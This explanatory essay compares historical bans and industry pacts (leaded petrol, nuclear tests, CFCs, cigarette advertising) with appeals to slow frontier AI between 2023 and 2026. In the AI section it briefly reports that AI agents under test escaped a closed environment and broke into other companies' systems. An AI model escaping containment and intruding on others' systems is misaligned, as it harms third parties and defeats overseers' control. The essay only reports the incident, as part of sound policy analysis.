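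The manufacturer had suspended sales before the conference. A committee of experts then examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. Because it had worked for only seven months and harm might take longer to appear, it asked the government to pay for further research. The government did not, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the lead industry did most of the research. The uproar made the factories safer but left sales of the fuel free to grow. Hamilton was right but could not yet prove it, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

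The American phase-down eventually began for a different reason: carmakers wanted lead out of petrol because it ruins catalytic converters. They planned to use converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required them to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within a few years. In October 1970, as Congress was finishing the act, carmakers said they could not meet the coming standards unless lead was removed from petrol, and General Motors announced that all its 1971 models would run on unleaded petrol, according to *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America*. General Motors had co-founded the company that sold the lead additive, but had sold its share in 1962.

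In January 1973, when refiners were using well over 200,000 tons of lead a year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that one unleaded grade be generally available by July 1974. Newell and Rogers date the start of the phase-down to that requirement. Limits on lead in all other petrol followed, on a schedule that allowed refiners an average of 1.4 grams per gallon in late 1976 and 0.5 grams in 1979. A trade journal article, *Lead stepdown threatens '77 U. S. gasoline crunch*, predicted that the limits would sharply reduce petrol production, and the EPA gave refiners until October 1980 to meet the 0.5-gram limit.

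Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely in step with the amount in petrol. This was the evidence Hamilton had lacked. When the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in 1982, refiners dropped their opposition to the rules, although they had always asked for deregulation. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, they did so because the public firmly opposed deregulation and because refiners that had already invested in making unleaded fuel did not want competitors to undercut them with cheap leaded fuel. The EPA won over many small refineries by letting them buy unused lead allowances from larger ones. It tightened the limits sharply in 1985 and 1986, and Congress required refiners to remove the last of the lead by 1996, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*.

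Other countries took much longer. In 2002 drivers in 117 countries were still using leaded petrol, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*. A partnership led by the UN agency helped 86 of them give it up, and Algeria, the last country using it, stopped in July 2021. In 2010 Innospec, by then the only maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying its products.

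No worldwide treaty required countries to stop using leaded petrol, though a 1998 regional treaty obliged its members, mostly in Europe, to phase it out for road vehicles. Most of the lead from exhausts settles near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit and need not wait for its neighbours. Within each country, though, the ban had to apply to every refiner. The public's influence was mostly indirect. Americans had demanded cleaner air, and the resulting law turned the car industry against lead.

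### Open-air nuclear tests

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at a Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb they had helped create unless Japan had first refused publicly announced terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Because the petition was secret, the scientists could not enlist the public, and they had no other power over the decision.

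Fallout later gave the public its own reason to object. On March 1, 1954, an American bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. A petition against nuclear weapons, started in a district of Tokyo, had gathered more than 30 million signatures by August 1955. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

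Volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth in 1958 to measure strontium-90. This radioactive substance falls on grass, passes into cows' milk, and settles in bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. The first results, in 1961, showed that levels had risen during the 1950s. That November about 50,000 American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against the arms race.

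In the meantime, the nuclear powers had tried restraint without a binding rule. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed within two weeks. Two months after resuming, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The informal pause between only three countries had lasted longer than most such arrangements, but it did not protect any of them against a rival that had prepared to resume.

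The negotiators wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments outside a country can easily detect a nuclear explosion in the open air, whereas a small one underground could be mistaken for an earthquake. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two sides therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, and more than 100 countries had joined them by the end of the year.

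Testing moved underground after the 1963 treaty. President Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising them an ambitious programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests in history took place underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. New fallout still dropped steeply after 1963, so the treaty ended most of the harm that had alarmed the public, but it did not slow the arms race.

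Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited mainly Pauling and two protest groups, rather than the government's arms-control experts, with moving the president towards the treaty. Wiesner favoured a test ban and may have wanted to be generous to its supporters. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into negotiating seriously. But the crisis alone doesn't explain why they chose to end the tests that caused fallout. Fallout had little to do with the danger of war and was the part of the arms race that parents worried about most.

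### CFCs before the treaty

Midgley, who had put lead into petrol, also led the team that developed CFCs as a refrigerant in 1928. CFCs do not burn and are hardly poisonous, so they replaced much more dangerous gases in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in foam, solvents and spray cans.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained why such a stable substance could be dangerous. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

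Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with more ozone, so one atom may destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but many Americans soon stopped buying spray cans, and in 1975 the company that made Johnson's wax dropped CFCs from its sprays. The government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, four years after the warning. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and the CFCs in them were easy to replace because pumps and roll-ons worked well and other propellants were often cheaper. Harrison's low estimate for such bans covers only protest, and shoppers probably contributed more.

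The ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, and most European countries kept their CFC sprays. By the mid-1980s world CFC production was back to about its 1974 level.

DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. It looked for substitutes but cut back the research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

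In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. The following year DuPont announced that it would support international limits, but it still refused to stop production. Three senators reminded DuPont of its promise, and on March 4, 1988, its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify stopping. On March 15 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont said it would phase CFCs out.

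The timing suggests that evidence changed DuPont's position, but the company could also afford the change. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Exxon had far more to lose by acting on its scientists' forecasts, because oil was its main business. Governments had also agreed to limits in Montreal before DuPont changed its position, so the company did not have to fear that competitors would take over its CFC customers.

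### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no country had to begin alone. Its first limits were too weak to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere, even if every member had obeyed them. But the members met regularly to review the science, and could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without every country having to ratify the change.

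| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the late 1990s |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

Members also had to restrict trade with non-members. From 1990 they could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs for its own people, but it would lose export markets. This appears to have influenced South Korea, which joined in 1992. The trade limits also protected chemical companies inside the treaty from competitors that might have moved production outside it.

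Poorer countries used few CFCs but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India still would not join without financial help, so in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They promised $160 million over three years, and $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

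The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had an unusually strong reason to act. Its government estimated that, even if no other country took part, cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1 trillion in benefits over the following decades, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A country rarely gains by burning less coal on its own, because it shares the benefits with other countries.

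Every country in the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Cheating has occurred. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one CFC had risen for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery.

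In 2009, NASA scientists simulated CFC production growing by 3% a year without controls and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Governments would surely have reacted long before then, so the simulation overstates what the treaty achieved compared with a later or weaker one. But chlorine stays in the stratosphere for decades, so even a ten-year delay would have done lasting damage.

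Public concern mattered most at the beginning and the end of this history. It led to the American spray ban, which showed companies that they could sell products without CFCs. In early 1988, as Friends of the Earth prepared a boycott, the largest British makers of spray cans promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1989. Protesters had much less to do with the details of the treaty, which diplomats, scientists and companies negotiated.

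### Cigarette advertising on television and radio

American companies stopped advertising cigarettes on radio and television in January 1971, but Americans kept smoking. The case is more useful as evidence of what companies want from a rule than as an example of success against smoking.

In 1950 researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Surgeon General confirmed the link in January 1964. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose fairness doctrine required broadcasters to present both sides of a controversial issue. The FCC agreed with him that the doctrine covered cigarette advertisements, so stations that carried them also had to broadcast messages against smoking. According to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, stations gave these messages about $50 million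 of airtime a year from 1968 to 1970. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year over those years.

The cigarette makers now faced a dilemma, which Judge J. Skelly Wright described in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1971). A company that stopped advertising would lose customers to its competitors. But the more the companies advertised, the more anti-smoking messages stations had to carry, and the more customers the whole industry lost. As in the ten-firm race, competing hurt the companies themselves, so all of them had reason to welcome a rule.

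In July 1969 the chairman of Philip Morris, speaking for all nine American cigarette makers, offered to end broadcast advertising by September 1970. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies asked for protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete. They feared that broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from the advertisements, would sue them for acting together and claim triple damages. The offer was not entirely voluntary, because the FCC was threatening to ban the advertisements. AI companies have since sought an antitrust waiver of their own.

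Congress instead passed a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which President Nixon signed in 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. The law also gave the industry some of what it wanted by delaying a separate regulator's plan to require health warnings in advertisements and stopping states from passing stricter rules on cigarette advertising. Most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared too, because stations no longer had cigarette advertisements to balance.

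Critics of the law think it made smoking more common. Doron reports that total cigarette sales rose by 2.5% a year over the next five years. But he compares this with the earlier fall in consumption per person, which exaggerates the change, because the number of American adults was growing by almost 2% a year. Consumption per person rose only slightly. Still, its earlier decline stopped, and the loss of the anti-smoking messages is a plausible reason. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, though it had made the companies compete harder beforehand. If so, removing the advertisements could not have done much to reduce smoking.

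The companies expected to save money. In 1968 the stockbroker Smith, Barney estimated that a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies. Doron calculates that the industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and says its spending stayed significantly below the 1964–71 average for the next five years. But Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, found that spending passed its old level within five years. Federal figures, which include coupons and other promotions, support Qi, showing that spending rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975. Prices rose by about 39% over the same period, so real spending had only just returned to its 1970 level as the companies found other ways to compete.

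It is harder to say whether the cigarette companies became more profitable. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, compared what the industry spent each year from 1963 to 2002 with the cheapest combination of labour, materials, advertising and other inputs that could have achieved the same sales. The average gap between the two fell by about 48% after the ban. Before the ban, the companies had spent far too much on broadcast advertising, and the industry as a whole would have done best to spend nothing on it. The study has no comparison industry, so other changes after 1970 may explain some of the improvement. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, also found that the ban reduced competition, as one would expect if companies could no longer introduce new brands on television.

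Investors may have been less convinced that the broadcast advertising ban helped cigarette makers. Economists can estimate a law's value to a company by comparing the company's share price movements with the rest of the market on days when the law became more likely. One such study found that the ban had helped the cigarette makers, but Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, repeated the exercise and got conflicting results. Wooster and Gallet (2005) examined 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that anti-smoking policies cost the industry about $1.5 billion. That figure includes the health warnings and the free anti-smoking messages, so the ban itself could still have helped the industry.

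Banzhaf's complaint is the most encouraging part of this history for campaigners. One person's appeal to a regulator led to free anti-smoking advertising, which seems to have worked better than the ban that replaced it. The free advertising made competition between cigarette companies harmful to the industry, which then asked Congress for a way to end it.

### Two agreements between carmakers

The cigarette companies could have tried to agree among themselves to stop advertising, without a law. American carmakers made such an agreement in June 1957, when their trade association resolved unanimously to stop advertising speed and to withdraw from stock-car racing. Time reported that they were tired of the expense. They were also worried about public opinion. A month earlier, a crash in an Italian road race had killed a driver, his co-driver and nine spectators, according to Jalopnik's *How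 The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight*.

The pledge had no penalties, and the companies soon found ways around it. By 1962 they were offering racing parts as "optional equipment" for ordinary cars, according to Speed Sport's *NASCAR In 1962*. General Motors also benefited when dealers and private drivers won races in its cars. Ford held back for longer, and its market share fell from 30% to 24% in two years, as Time reported in 1963. Old-fashioned styling was partly to blame, but Ford's managers thought racing would help. In June 1962 Henry Ford II withdrew from the pledge, saying the others were not keeping it, and Chrysler followed, according to Auto Roundup's *Why Didn't AMC/Rambler Go High Performance Like GM, Ford & Chrysler?*.

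The pledge may have prevented some advertisements from being published for a few years, but it did not make cars slower. Engines kept getting larger and more powerful through the early 1960s, according to EBSCO.

The same carmakers may have had more success with an agreement that harmed the public. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. According to Time, the government said the companies could have fitted one device, which cost buyers $5 to $10, a year earlier than they did. It also accused them of lying when they said that exhaust controls for 1966 models were technologically impossible, and of fitting the controls only because outside companies had developed similar ones. The carmakers denied wrongdoing.

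Nobody proved the carmakers' conspiracy in court. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, and the companies refused any settlement that required them to admit liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The 1969 settlement forbade them to share confidential information about emission controls or to conspire to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Cities and states that hoped to win damages had wanted a trial. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, which combined later private suits, the plaintiffs accepted that they did not have to prove any specific delay.

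If the pact existed, its members would have found it easy to keep. A driver who buys a car with pollution controls pays their full cost, but everyone in the city shares the cleaner air. A carmaker that fitted the controls early would therefore have gained few customers. It might also have shown regulators that the controls were practical, leading them to require controls across the industry. Breaking the 1957 pledge, by contrast, sold cars. Agreements between competitors last when breaking them brings no profit, so an industry may find it easier to hold back a safety device than a dangerous product.

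Both kinds of agreement are suspect under antitrust law. This protects the public from pacts like the one the government alleged, but it also makes companies nervous about pacts that might do some good. Chrysler complained that the charges would discourage joint work on pollution, which the government had encouraged. A law such as the cigarette ban avoids the problem because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything. A general exemption from antitrust law is riskier. When the tobacco companies sought one in a legal settlement in the late 1990s, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warned against immunity that was unnecessary, imprecise or too broad.

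### How long the warnings took

| Practice | Prominent warning | First binding limit | Years between them | Practice ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1974, United States | 49 | 2021 |
| Open-air nuclear tests | 1954 | 1963 | 9 | 1980 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, United States | 4 | 2010, with small exceptions |
| Broadcast cigarette advertising | 1964 | 1971, United States | 7 | 1971, United States |

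The delay between warning and ban depends on what counts as a warning. The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took 21 years, counting from the 1950 studies that linked smoking to cancer. Leaded petrol still has one legal use, as fuel for many small aircraft.

For other hazards, several decades have commonly passed between warning and action. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces when the first warnings about a series of hazards appeared and how people responded. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but the European Union did not agree to ban asbestos until 1999. Researchers found in 1938 that the synthetic hormone DES caused cancer in animals, but American doctors went on prescribing it to pregnant women until 1971. A second volume (2013) added cases including leaded petrol. In most of the new cases, according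 to PreventionWeb, people ignored the warnings until damage was inevitable, though five showed the benefits of a quick response.

These volumes mostly collect warnings that proved correct, so they can't show how often early warnings are wrong. The 2013 volume reviewed 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones. Many of the others concerned risks that were real or that scientists had not settled. This suggests that needless regulation is rare, but the list came from complaints about regulation, so it leaves out the many warnings that governments and the public forgot.

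Stronger evidence did not reliably bring faster action. Governments restricted CFC sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, but they were slower to act on leaded petrol, even though doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. The public was worried about CFC sprays, and good substitutes were available. Leaded petrol was backed by a profitable industry, and the harm to each child was too small for parents to notice.

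### What the successful rules had in common

In all four cases, people could keep most of what they valued. Other ingredients raised the octane of petrol, generals could test bombs underground, other chemicals cooled refrigerators, and cigarette makers could advertise in magazines. Some of these substitutes existed from the start, but companies developed the best replacements for CFCs only after it was clear that regulation was coming. Policy therefore helped to create those replacements, as it had with solar power.

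Some of the most powerful producers also came to prefer a common rule, usually after resisting it at first. Carmakers wanted to protect their catalytic converters, refiners wanted to protect their investments, DuPont wanted customers for its new chemicals, and cigarette makers wanted to stop paying for advertising that gave none of them an advantage. Public pressure helped change their position by making the old practice more expensive or a future ban more likely. In nuclear testing the competitors were governments, but they too could accept the treaty once it left their weapons programmes largely intact.

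Outsiders could also tell when somebody broke the rules. Chemists could test petrol, aircraft could collect fallout, instruments could detect CFCs in the air, and television viewers could see cigarette advertisements. But the 1957 pledge shows that detection is not enough. Everybody could see Pontiacs winning races, but no carmaker had any way to punish General Motors. By contrast, refiners faced fines, and countries outside the Montreal Protocol faced trade limits. The test-ban treaty had no formal penalty, but a country that broke it could expect its rivals to start testing again.

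The cases also differ in how many countries had to take part. Only the CFC treaty combined trade limits with payments to poorer countries. It needed both because CFCs released anywhere damage ozone everywhere, and countries that did not yet have many refrigerators had little reason to join. Countries could give up leaded petrol one at a time, and the United States could ban broadcast cigarette advertising on its own. The test ban achieved a great deal without France or China because they carried out far fewer tests than the countries that signed. A rule has to bind more competitors when the harm spreads further and when those left out can do more damage.

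Mass protest was not essential. Millions of people signed petitions against nuclear tests, but few outside the United States demonstrated against leaded petrol, and the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising began with a lawyer's letter. The public had more influence on which harms governments took seriously than on how governments ended them.

The rules were also narrow. Leaded petrol and CFCs were *halted*, with small exceptions, while driving and refrigeration kept growing. The nuclear arms race and cigarette marketing were *redirected*. None of the rules required an industry to give up its main product or a government to give up its weapons, which is probably one reason they passed.

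## What appeals have done to the AI race since 2023

The first widely known appeal about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, came mainly from people outside the companies that build them. By 2026 those companies' own chief executives were calling for a slowdown. The companies have started to hold back a little, but AI is still improving faster than it was a year ago.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

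On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

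No leading developer agreed to stop. In May 2023 Google released PaLM 2 and announced that it was already training a more powerful model, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Google was training Gemini for much of the six months that the pause was meant to cover. No model released in that time was clearly better than GPT-4, but frontier models take many months to build, so the lack of a better one doesn't show that training had paused. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI probably would have waited without the letter, since Altman criticised it and the company had only just released GPT-4.

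Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the dangers that mattered. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time the models were worth studying, companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to building better ones.

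The letter probably had more influence on politics. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months before the letter, had already caught governments' attention.

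In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No company changed its plans, and several had publicly made superintelligence their goal.

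### Protests in 2026

Street protests about the dangers of advanced AI have been tiny. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest yet, in London in February 2026. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched to Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Among other things, they demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did. A company loses nothing by making that promise unless its rivals also agree, so it is much easier to accept than pausing alone.

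The subject may partly explain the low turnout. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. It scored each harm by how willing people were to act on it. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, and human extinction 14.

Some campaigners have responded by looking for allies. Unions, religious groups and conservative family organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. These groups represent far more people than have ever marched against superintelligence, though signing a declaration takes little effort.

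### Appeals from inside the companies

Amodei published two long essays on AI's dangers in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the January essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The other essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello.

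In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its models were writing more than 80% of its code. Researchers worry that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next faster than people can check the results.

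In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into other companies' systems. Other developers reported milder incidents. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves, without stopping it. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need.

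The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with someone outside the companies checking that every company did.

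According to the statement, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is almost exactly how Schelling would have described the collective-action problem. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is what Askell and colleagues had hoped such letters could do.

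On September 12, Amodei went further and called for a three-step slowdown. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

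The second step may be illegal without government help, because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver allowing companies to discuss safety. The cigarette makers had asked for similar protection in 1969. A waiver from Washington would not protect the companies in the European Union, which abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

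Amodei's figures show why the third step matters. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. But he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that slowing by more than this lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Democracies can therefore gain at most a year by slowing down together. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold China back, such as the tighter limits on chip exports that Anthropic wants.

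### The replies

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's main rivals answered within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's support was surprising, though Anthropic rents a great deal of computing capacity from him.

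Only Altman made a specific promise, to give outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

President Trump was much less receptive. Two days after the essay appeared, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". At the end of September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

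The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Open Magazine). But Amodei's third step is impossible without China, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), even though the two countries had just agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

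### Where the companies held back

OpenAI was the first to change what it did. Altman said the July incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. It also shut down the research model involved and restricted access to it. OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it had never intended to release that model.

In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after another security failure (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

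On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November until at least January. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

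A six-week delay should slow Anthropic only slightly over a year. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company made no progress for six weeks and kept up that speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before. The actual loss should be smaller, because work other than pretraining can continue.

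Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time between models, and a 90-day wait would cover nearly all of it. Even then, researchers could keep using the previous model, so they would miss out only on the new model's improvements over it.

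Any agreed limit on the speed of AI development needs a way to measure that speed. Anthropic proposed some metrics in September, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text.

In December OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing data on how fast their models improve. They disagree about the unit of measurement and about when to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). Digital Journal also reported that Amodei would back a global pause if China were included, which is close to what the San Francisco protesters had demanded in March.

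Outsiders will find AI progress harder to check than lead in petrol. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but competitors and the public therefore have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

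### Where they kept racing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Five months later Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier*. These positions are consistent, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma may refuse to hold back alone and still want everyone to hold back together.

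The autumn's promises did not stop the companies from releasing better models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

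Investors and companies also kept putting money into AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share sale on record. Fortune's figures show Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planning capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. According to Axios, about 40% of the value of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

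Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Other news may have moved them, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes companies can afford some restraint, though it also suggests that this delay cost Anthropic little.

### Laws, elections and data centres

No American law yet limits how fast frontier AI may develop or how capable it may become. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

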